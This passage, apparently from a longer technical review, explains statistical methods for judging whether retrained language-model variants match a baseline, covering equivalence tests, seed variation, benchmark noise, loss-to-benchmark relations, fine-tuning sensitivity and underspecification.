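The starting assumption is now that the networks differ by a relevant amount, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. The standard procedure, which Schuirmann described in 1987, splits H₀ into two parts and tests each separately. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies it to repeated training runs. With Δ̂ for the measured difference and SE for its standard error, the two statistics are

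T₋ = (Δ̂ + δ) / SE    and    T₊ = (Δ̂ − δ) / SE

A large T₋ is evidence that the variant is not better by δ or more, and a strongly negative T₊ is evidence that it is not worse by δ or more. The researcher may claim equivalence if T₋ > t and T₊ < −t, where t is the 1 − α quantile of Student's t distribution and α is the accepted risk of a false claim, usually 5 per cent. Using two tests doesn't double that risk, because if the true difference is at least δ in size, one of the two rejections would be an error, which has probability at most α.

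The same rule is easier to read as a confidence interval:

−δ < Δ̂ − t·SE    and    Δ̂ + t·SE < δ

The whole 1 − 2α interval has to lie inside the tolerance. Each side is tested at level α, so a test at 5 per cent uses a 90 per cent interval. When the runs are not paired and the two recipes vary by different amounts, the error rate is only approximately α, so *Equivalence testing and run-count design* checks the actual rate by simulation.

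The argument from retraining usually needs only half of this. A variant that predicts better than the baseline also performs the task, so the researcher has to rule out only that it is worse by δ or more. This is a non-inferiority test, and its condition is

Δ̂ + t·SE < δ

The two-sided version is useful when an improvement would also be a problem, for example when a researcher wants to show that an added gate replaced the sink's function and did nothing else.

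For Wang's three seeds, t is 2.92 and the 90 per cent interval for Δ runs from −0.035 to +0.014 nats. With a tolerance δ of 0.01, the experiment shows neither equivalence nor non-inferiority. With a tolerance of 0.02, it shows non-inferiority but not equivalence, since the sink logit may have helped by more than 0.02. When the interval crosses the tolerance, the result is undecided, because showing a mismatch would require the whole interval to lie beyond δ.

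### Choosing the tolerance

The conclusion depends on the tolerance δ, and a researcher who picks δ after seeing the results can nearly always find a value that gives the desired answer. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets δ to 3 points on a 100-point scale for human ratings of translations, because 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and is below the typical level of agreement between raters. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points, so readers can apply a looser tolerance.

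Few retraining studies have used such a test on pretraining loss. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) is an exception. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The study compared ten pairs of models with different routing arrangements:

| Tolerance (nats) | Pairs found equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 of 10 |
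| 0.03 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 10 |

Changing the tolerance by 0.01 nats changes the verdict on half of the pairs. The study also included a model that should fail the test, with a different kind of router. Its loss was 0.033 nats below that of the best model in the main group, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.025 to 0.041. It fails at a tolerance of 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 is too loose to separate models that the study treats as different.

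The tolerance also has a lower limit. Two runs of one configuration, differing only in their seed, ended 0.013 nats apart, and two runs of another ended 0.003 nats apart. With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the first pair would not have counted as a match.

Tolerances are easier to compare in nats than in perplexity. The models in the routing study have a perplexity of roughly 30, so a difference of 0.02 nats changes their perplexity by about 0.6. For a model with a perplexity of 10, the same difference changes it by 0.2.

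### What a gap is worth in training tokens

Few people have an intuition for whether a difference of 0.006 nats is large. One way to judge is to estimate how much more text a network would have to train on to make up the difference.

Sun and colleagues provide a rough exchange rate, since doubling their baseline's training to 200 billion tokens lowered its loss by 0.061 nats. If the loss falls steadily with each doubling, a gap of g nats costs a factor of

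2^(g / 0.061)

in tokens. For g = 0.01 the factor is 1.12, so the gap is worth about 12 per cent more training text. Since the underlying perplexities are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 15 per cent, and it also rests on a single run at each length. A gap worth almost this much text can disappear in the rounding of Sun and colleagues' table.

The extra training changed the baseline's structures too. The share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0 to 63.3 per cent, and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. A researcher who trains a variant for longer to close a gap in loss therefore has to measure the structure again.

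A published scaling law gives a second estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models in 2022, the work behind the model Chinchilla, and fitted a formula for the final loss of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants did not fit the data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the printed values worse. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure, by reading the loss off each point's colour, and obtained

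L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first term is the loss that remains however large the network and the data set become. The second term is the cost of having a finite network, and the third is the cost of having finite data. More text can reduce only the third. At 120 billion tokens, the budget in Qiu and colleagues' main experiments, it comes to 0.185 nats. To make up a gap g, the tokens have to increase by a factor of

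(0.185 / (0.185 − g))^(1/0.3658)

This gives the following prices for gaps between Qiu and colleagues' variants and their closest counterparts.

| Variant | Gap (nats) | Tokens needed, relative to 120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention, clipped at 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.5% more |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 0.003 | 5% more |
| Plain model, clipped at 1,000 | 0.006 | 9% more |
| Sigmoid GLU | 0.011 | 18% more |
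| DynamicTanh with both kinds of gate | 0.018 | 32% more |
| DynamicTanh with gated attention | 0.084 | 5.3 times as many |
| Plain DynamicTanh | 0.252 | no amount is enough |

The last row follows because the gap of 0.252 nats is larger than the whole third term, so a network of the same size that followed this formula could not improve by that much even with unlimited text.

These token estimates are only illustrative. The formula describes other networks, trained on other text with another tokenizer, and for 2 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens it gives a loss of 2.28, whereas Qiu and colleagues' baseline reached 1.964. Only the formula's slope is useful here, and that is uncertain too. For a doubling from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the formula gives an improvement of 0.044 nats, less than the 0.061 that Sun and colleagues measured. (For a doubling from 10 to 20 billion it gives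 0.103, so the measured value is closer to the prediction for the stated budget of 100 billion than to the one for the 10 billion implied by the listed training steps.) With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, closing the 0.006-nat gap takes 8 per cent more tokens instead of 9. With those constants, the 0.252-nat gap could also be closed in principle, but only with about 1,700 times as much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on how to divide a budget between parameters and tokens holds up well. That is reassuring about the general picture, but it doesn't test estimates as fine as these.

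The amount of extra text needed to close a gap also affects what the gap means. If 9 per cent more text brought the clipped model to the plain baseline's loss, activations above 1,000 would make training more efficient, but the task would not require them. That conclusion would not follow if no realistic amount of text would close the gap. The clipped model would have to be trained on the extra text to find out whether it catches up, because its loss may fall more slowly than the formula predicts, or its training may break down.

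Someone who only wants to know whether a structure is safe to remove can base the tolerance on the resources required. If a model without outliers needs far fewer resources to run, 9 per cent more training may be worthwhile. But for a claim about what training selects for, even a gap of 0.003 nats, if reliable, would be evidence that the structure helps.

The formula can also be used to estimate how extra parameters affect the loss, which is useful when a variant has more of them. If each of Sun and colleagues' per-channel gates is a full matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the gates add about 540 million parameters, or 8 per cent. According to the formula, that increase alone would lower the loss by 0.005 nats, about half of the gated model's apparent advantage over the baseline.

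### A benchmark of 1,319 questions

Benchmark scores are much noisier than losses. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared ways of adding a gate to the attention blocks of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. One of their benchmarks is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. These are three of the fifteen models in their table:

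| Model | Perplexity | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.026 | 73.07 | 58.79 | 52.92 | 60.26 |
| Gate on the key vectors | 6.016 | 72.88 | 59.18 | 50.49 | 61.74 |
| Gate on the output of attention | 5.761 | 74.64 | 60.82 | 55.27 | 62.20 |

The model with gated keys has almost exactly the baseline's perplexity, with a difference in loss of less than 0.002 nats, but it scores 2.43 points lower on GSM8K, solving 666 questions to the baseline's 698. This gap alone doesn't establish damage to mathematical ability that is not reflected in the loss.

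First, though, the difference has to be larger than the noise from the choice of questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

which is 1.95 points here. The 95 per cent interval is the measured difference plus or minus 3.8 points, so it runs from −6.2 to +1.4. The scores are compatible with serious damage and with a slight improvement.

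This calculation treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Pairing the answers removes that shared variation. Let b be the share of questions that only the baseline solved and c the share that only the variant solved. The difference is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

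Questions that both models solved, or that both failed, no longer add any noise. The gain depends on how often the models disagree, which the published scores don't reveal:

| Questions that exactly one model solved | 95% interval for the difference in points |
|---|---|
| 50% (as if the answers were unrelated) | −6.2 to +1.4 |
| 25% | −5.1 to +0.3 |
| 15% | −4.5 to −0.3 |
| 5% | −3.6 to −1.2 |

The same two scores are therefore statistically different if and only if the models disagree on fewer than about 20 per cent of questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the likely figure. It trained models of up to 410 million parameters from ten seeds each and measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On multiple-choice questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If right and wrong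 answers on GSM8K agreed to that degree, the two models would disagree on 25 per cent of questions, and the interval would just include zero. Larger models on a different kind of test may agree more or less than this.

Pairing matters even more for a claim of equivalence. With 25 per cent disagreement, the 90 per cent interval extends 2.3 points on either side of the measured difference, so a comparison on GSM8K could not establish a match to within 2 points even if both models solved the same number of questions. The tolerance would have to be about 4 points to give an 80 per cent chance of establishing a match between two truly equal models. A tolerance of 1 point would require about 21,000 questions for the same chance. Published comparisons that report scores "on par" with a baseline seldom use test sets that large.

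Non-inferiority is easier to show when the variant scores higher. The gate on the attention output, the type that removes sinks, raised the GSM8K score by 2.35 points. Even without pairing, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to +5.5 points, which rules out a loss of more than 1 point. The variant would still fail a two-sided test at any tolerance below 5.5 points.

The gated-key model also has the lowest GSM8K score of all fifteen, and the lowest of many noisy scores is probably low partly by bad luck. Three models in the table that simply had more parameters than the baseline all had better perplexities than it did, yet two of them scored lower than the baseline on GSM8K, at 52.16 and 52.54. Differences of that size are well within the noise.

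### Variation between training runs

Even a perfect test of two trained networks compares only those two networks. The same training recipe would have produced a somewhat different network with another seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the data. A claim about recipes has to account for this variation, and the uncertainty it causes can be reduced only by more training runs, not by more test questions.

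In the routing study, two seeds of one configuration differed by 0.013 nats, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.005 to 0.021. With one network per seed, this interval can only reflect uncertainty from the choice of evaluation text. It shows that the two networks differ, even though they were trained with the same recipe. If a researcher had found the same gap and interval between a baseline and a variant, they would have suggested that the change of recipe caused the difference.

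Van der Wal and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on how often a run goes wrong. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using the same settings and ten seeds per size. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. No run at the smaller sizes did. If one run in five goes wrong in this way, a comparison of one baseline run with one variant run has a 36 per cent chance of including at least one bad run. With only ten runs, though, the true rate of bad runs could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. The weight statistics of the two bad runs diverged from those of the others well before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues could recognize this as abnormal only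 because they had eight normal runs to compare with.

The number of seeds determines how small a tolerance an experiment can support. If a researcher trains the baseline and the variant from the same k seeds, and the differences between them for each seed have a standard deviation s, the 90 per cent interval extends t·s/√k on either side of the average difference. For Wang's three seeds at 350 million parameters, s is 0.0145 nats. The last column assumes a smaller standard deviation.

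| Seeds per recipe | Half-width if s = 0.0145 (nats) | Half-width if s = 0.005 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Going from two seeds to three helps most, because two differences give a very poor estimate of how much the differences vary. Even in the less noisy case, showing a match to within 0.006 nats takes about five seeds, and more if the average difference isn't zero.

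The single results that Sun and colleagues report for each configuration fall short of this, as do those in Qiu and colleagues' 2025 and 2026 papers. Wang's three seeds are better, but at 350 million parameters they support only a loose tolerance. The plain DynamicTanh model's gap of 0.252 nats is 17 times the standard deviation of Wang's differences, so these limitations don't matter there. They matter a great deal for the gaps of 0.003 to 0.011 nats, and equally for the claim that a variant has no penalty at all.

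Cost is the obvious reason for single runs, though some laboratories can afford more. In 2024, according to Van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed. Those models were the same size as Sun and colleagues' models and were trained on twice as much text.

Repeating only the baseline takes less compute. If five baseline runs have a standard deviation s, and the variant's runs vary by the same amount, the 90 per cent interval for a single variant run extends 2.3s on either side of the measured difference. This design would support a tolerance of 0.01 nats if s were below about 0.004. The same baseline runs could then be used for every variant in a table. However, the assumption of equal variation is doubtful for some variants. The plain model clipped at 1,000 had frequent loss spikes, so its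 final loss probably varies more from seed to seed than the baseline's.

Averaging a model's results over the last few checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) takes almost no extra effort. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which draws on 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that this consistently made evaluations more reliable. Averaging smooths out fluctuations within a run, but it can't show that the whole run was unlucky, so it doesn't replace additional seeds.

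## Benchmark scores and further training

A variant can match its baseline on pretraining loss, even when the comparison uses enough seeds and a tight tolerance, and still solve fewer mathematics problems or be harder to train for a new task. The loss is an average over all the tokens of ordinary text, few of which test either ability. Researchers had already seen different architectures reach the same loss but perform differently on later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that this can happen even when the architecture is the same. Much of the later debate starts from their result.

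### Equal loss on artificial text

Liu and colleagues wanted networks that had reached the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for real text. They therefore generated artificial text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states, each of which emits a token) and OPT, an existing family of language models. The networks learned to fill in a masked token instead of predicting the next one. For all three kinds of text, the researchers could compute the true probability of a masked token given the rest of its sentence, and so the minimum loss, which was 3.196 nats for the grammar text.

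To measure ability on the grammar text, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal vectors. The classifier had to identify the symbol at a given place in the sentence's parse tree. They then changed the training algorithm by adding an objective designed to spoil the vectors for such tasks without raising the loss. These are the results for networks with 235 million parameters:

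| Network | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical network whose internal vectors are the true probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst results of the three.

Two other methods also produced differences in ability that the loss did not reflect. Continuing to train after the loss had converged raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 points on the hidden Markov text. Larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three kinds of text, although researchers would not treat networks of different sizes as matched in a retraining experiment.

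The losses of the two trained networks in the table are within 0.008 and 0.010 nats of the minimum. This excess is the average divergence between a network's predictions and the true probabilities, so both networks predict almost the same thing on this text, and a test of their predictions alone could hardly tell them apart. They differ in the internal vectors that the classifier uses, so the experiment is better evidence about further training than about benchmarks that a language model answers directly. On real text, two networks with equal loss may also differ in their predictions, since each can be better on different tokens.

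Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness, which they measure with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all the weights. A small trace means that the loss rises slowly when the weights move in a random direction. Their argument runs as follows:

- Even at the minimum loss, each batch of text still pushes the weights around, because the text itself is partly unpredictable.
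- At such a point, the covariance of these random pushes equals the Hessian, so the pushes are largest in the steepest directions.
- The weights therefore drift along the set Γ of minimum-loss solutions towards flatter ones:

dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr[∇²L(θ)]

On a third grammar task, the ordinary network scored 55.7 per cent and had a trace of 8.0, while the sabotaged one scored 50.2 per cent and had a trace of 19.3. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, but the experiments used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. The harmful objective may also have changed many things besides flatness.

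*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the flatness explanation on models further trained on customer tasks. A closely related measure of flatness responded to learning rate and batch size as the theory predicts. But among runs with matched loss, it did not reliably rank the models by judged quality, and even the direction of the relation varied. Validation loss did rank the models, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with better judged quality. The flatness explanation could still hold for pretraining, which this study did not test.

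Liu and colleagues' pairs of models show that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability. But because the experiments used artificial text and a deliberately harmful objective, they provide little evidence of how often ordinary changes to a training recipe produce such pairs.

### How loss translates into test results

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined this on real text with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They built on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), and fitted curves of the form

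L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^p + E_test

Here L_text is the loss on ordinary text, and L_test is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The E terms are the lowest losses that training on a given corpus can reach, and K and p are fitted constants. Pretraining loss is a sound proxy for test loss if the baseline and the variant lie on the same curve, because equal loss on text then implies equal loss on the test, but not if the change of recipe moves the variant to a new curve.

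Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture shifted it a little, and changing the model size barely shifted it. Some of the underlying figures, for networks of about 420 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, show the size of these effects. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a state-space model.

| Network | Pretraining text | Loss on that text | Average loss on five corpora | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Average of five tests |
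|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.58 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.63 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The two Llama networks have the same average loss across the five corpora, yet their test losses differ by 0.74. This is good news for retraining experiments, which normally keep the text fixed. But the architecture is not irrelevant. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama and Mamba match to two decimal places on the text they trained on and differ by 0.16 on the tests. That is small beside the effect of the data and large beside the gaps in pretraining loss that divide the studies of outliers. (All of these tests measure loss, not the share of correct answers.)

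Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that optimizer settings don't affect how loss translates into accuracy, but they tested a narrow range. They varied the schedule and tried two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay. Because the runs with plain Adam generally failed to converge, they left them out and in effect compared versions of AdamW. They also point to earlier work in which growing a network layer by layer during training did change the relationship between loss and accuracy.

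Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer matters more than this. An architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer affects which of those it can reach. Their evidence is slight, and they liken it to thought experiments. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with AdamW from the same starting weights. The Shampoo networks also used fewer dimensions to represent the images.

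A larger example is *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that studied gradient sinks), which modifies AdamW to favour solutions on which different sources of text agree. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of several batches, all computed at the same weights. Nexus takes a small step after each batch, computes the next gradient from the new position, and passes the total displacement to AdamW in place of the gradient. This favours weights at which a step that reduces the loss on one batch also reduces it on the next.

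The reasoning behind it is simple in an idealized case. Suppose that the loss on each of K sources is a bowl of the same curvature a, and that the lowest points of the bowls scatter with variance σ². For a network with training loss C, the expected loss on a new source drawn from the same distribution is

C + aσ²/K

Two networks can share C and differ in σ², and then the one with the smaller scatter does better on new material.

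Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on the same data, with the same settings apart from the one that Nexus adds:

| Measure | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 36.6 | 36.6 |
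| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1 | 40.3 |

If the GSM8K scores come from all 1,319 questions, a gain of 15 points is nearly eight times the standard error from the choice of questions. However, the table gives no spread across seeds, and at 1 billion parameters the gain on GSM8K was only 2 points. Luck is a less likely explanation for the higher average, because all four Nexus runs in a sweep of the added setting scored above AdamW, including one whose loss was 0.016 nats higher than AdamW's. Another optimizer, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 nats and raised the average by 2.3 points, while Nexus raised the average by more with almost the same loss as AdamW.

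When models are trained on the same text with a similar recipe, their pretraining loss is usually a good guide to their average test results, but changing the optimizer can break this relation. Researchers have to test the variants to find out whether removing sinks or massive activations also breaks it.

### Averages, profiles and single answers

A claim that two networks "match on benchmarks" can mean, from least to most demanding, that they have the same average score, that they have the same score on each benchmark, or that they get the same questions right.

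Two networks can have similar average scores but differ on individual benchmarks, because the differences cancel. The Llama and Mamba networks trained on C4 differ by only 0.03 in average test loss, but Mamba is 0.29 better on MMLU and 0.09 worse on ARC-Easy. An average also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Nexus would have gained more than 3.2 points if the set had contained more mathematics. If a theory links a structure to a particular ability, testing whether removing the structure damaged that ability requires comparing scores on individual benchmarks.

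Equal scores on a benchmark can in turn hide different answers. Suppose that networks A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 questions. All of the following are possible:

| Relation between the answers | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Questions on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 600 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| Cohen's κ of 0.5 | 480 | 120 | 120 | 280 | 24% |
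| Unrelated | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 | 48% |
| As different as possible | 200 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 80% |

Real networks fall somewhere in the middle. Van der Wal and colleagues found a κ of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions between networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds, so retraining an *unchanged* baseline might produce a row like the second. Chen and colleagues report that Nexus solved more than 95 per cent of the GSM8K and HumanEval problems that AdamW had solved. On GSM8K, Nexus therefore lost at most 2.2 percentage points on problems AdamW had solved and gained at most 17.2 on problems AdamW had not, so the two disagreed on between 15 and about 19 per cent of questions. On HumanEval they disagreed on between 4 and about 8 per cent. A network with a different optimizer and a much higher score may agree with its baseline more closely than two small networks that differ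 only in their seed, though the models and tests are too different for a strict comparison.

Requiring identical answers is therefore too strict for a claim about what a task requires, because even two runs of the baseline recipe would not meet that standard. A sensible criterion is that the variant disagrees with the baseline no more than a second baseline run does. Someone who wants to swap one model for another in a working product may still care about the raw disagreement rate. With 24 per cent disagreement and no change in accuracy, 120 out of every 1,000 questions change from a right answer to a wrong one.

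### Response to further training

Almost every language model in use has been fine-tuned, which means that after pretraining it went through a shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as examples of how to follow instructions. Two networks can have the same loss and the same score on every benchmark at the end of pretraining and still respond differently to fine-tuning.

The best-known evidence concerns the length of pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for instruction following. They searched for the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints trained on more text always scored higher. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens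 scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on general benchmarks. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

The checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity, and beyond some point more pretraining made the noisy model worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. When they tuned the rate for the new task, the damage disappeared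 on some data sets and remained on others.

They also derive the effect in a linear network with two layers of size d × d, which learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But the weights that carry the feature also amplify noise, and noise of variance γ² in each weight adds an error of 2dγ²σ. Learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by

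(2dγ² − σ)σ

This is negative for strong features and positive for those weaker than 2dγ². Learning a feature below that threshold adds more fragility than benefit.

On the same tests, OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to decline. The smaller model's decline seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose networks improved when training continued past convergence. Springer and colleagues reply that pretraining on web text rarely converges, so the two studies describe different situations.

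Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, accept the effect but doubt that the number of tokens causes it, and attribute it instead to the decay of the learning rate. In simple settings, training at a learning rate η raises the sharpness of the solution (the largest curvature of the loss) to about 2/η and holds it there, so lowering the rate allows sharper solutions. A sharper solution changes more when fine-tuning moves the weights. Two of the models they studied, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained at a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell only at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

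Springer and colleagues' results on small models don't settle the dispute, because a longer run whose learning rate falls to zero also spends more updates at low learning rates. The constant phase of SmolLM3's training comes closer to a test, because the learning rate stayed the same as the number of training tokens grew. Fine-tuning did not disturb the model's internal vectors more as that phase went on. However, this is a single run, and Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causation.

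Other experiments support a role for sharpness. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained without learning rate decay did worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Models trained with decay were two to three times sharper, and the correlation between sharpness and performance after fine-tuning was −0.71. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides stronger evidence than a correlation between finished models, because it used an optimizer designed to find flat solutions.

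Weight decay can also reverse a ranking. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model had a pretraining loss of 2.6088 nats with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.7064 nats with a weight decay of 1.0, but the second model did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The 0.098-nat gap is larger than the gain Sun and colleagues got from doubling their training text, so the second model would have failed to match under any tolerance discussed so far.

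This matters for studies of sinks because the same settings also affect them. When Sun and colleagues kept the learning rate at its peak, more heads had sinks and perplexity was worse. After fine-tuning, that network might outperform the baseline, and a researcher who saw only that result could wrongly attribute the improvement to the extra sinks.

A fair comparison of how two networks respond to fine-tuning has to measure both what they learn and what they keep. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned several 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and found that, at the same fine-tuning loss, runs with higher rates had lost more general ability. Using a single rate for both networks could therefore favour either one. It is better to run the same range of rates on each and compare the general scores they retain at equal performance on the new task. Like any competence measured after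 pretraining, the result is evidence about whether a structure is safe to remove, not about whether pretraining selected for it.

### Too many measures

Each added measure makes a mismatch more likely, so a critic could object that a long enough list guarantees one. The arithmetic supports this objection. If two recipes are truly equal, ten independent significance tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one false difference, and twenty have a 64 per cent chance. Equivalence tests can instead fail to confirm a true match. If each of ten independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true match, a variant that matches on every measure will pass all ten only 11 per cent of the time.

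Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing measures before the experiment, based on the claim they are testing. If the claim is that next-token training selects for attention sinks, the relevant measure is the training objective, and a lower GSM8K score is irrelevant. If the claim is that engineers can drop sinks from a model they will fine-tune as an assistant, the relevant measures are instruction following and retained ability after fine-tuning, with a tolerance for each. Requiring a match on every measure does not raise the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, but it requires larger tests and more seeds.

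The Nexus results show why researchers should name their measures before seeing the scores. Nexus's score on GPQA dropped by 3.2 points, which is about one standard error for the 448 questions in the main set. Someone who went through the eight benchmarks afterwards could pick out that drop and report that Nexus damages scientific reasoning. The drop might justify a new experiment with GPQA named in advance. Researchers can still name only easy measures, so their conclusions should be limited to the measures they named. Matching on loss and two multiple-choice tests is not enough to show that a variant is "equally capable".

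## Robustness outside the test distribution

Pretraining loss measures how well a network predicts text like its training text, and most benchmark questions are tidy. But users also misspell words, ask about unfamiliar subjects and sometimes try to make a model fail. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between a network's training inputs and the inputs it receives later. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new inputs like those in training, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy under a shift. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often a small one, that someone chose because it causes an error.

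Sometimes a network fails under a distribution shift because it learned to rely on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so identically trained networks should all share this defect. In other cases, the training data doesn't determine how the network will behave under the shift. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differ on other data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, then determines which of these networks it returns.

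A retraining experiment can still work when the baseline and variant share a defect. Underspecification is a bigger problem because it makes even two runs of the same recipe differ.

### A hundred copies of BERT and fifty image classifiers

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times on MNLI, a data set for training models to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on new MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and on average two networks agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels.

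The same networks were then tested on HANS, a diagnostic set on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This gives the wrong answer when the subject and object are swapped, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and on another type of pair it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. The variation was concentrated in one of the six main categories in HANS, and results in the other five were reasonably consistent.

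The good and bad networks seem to be different solutions. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss surface, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

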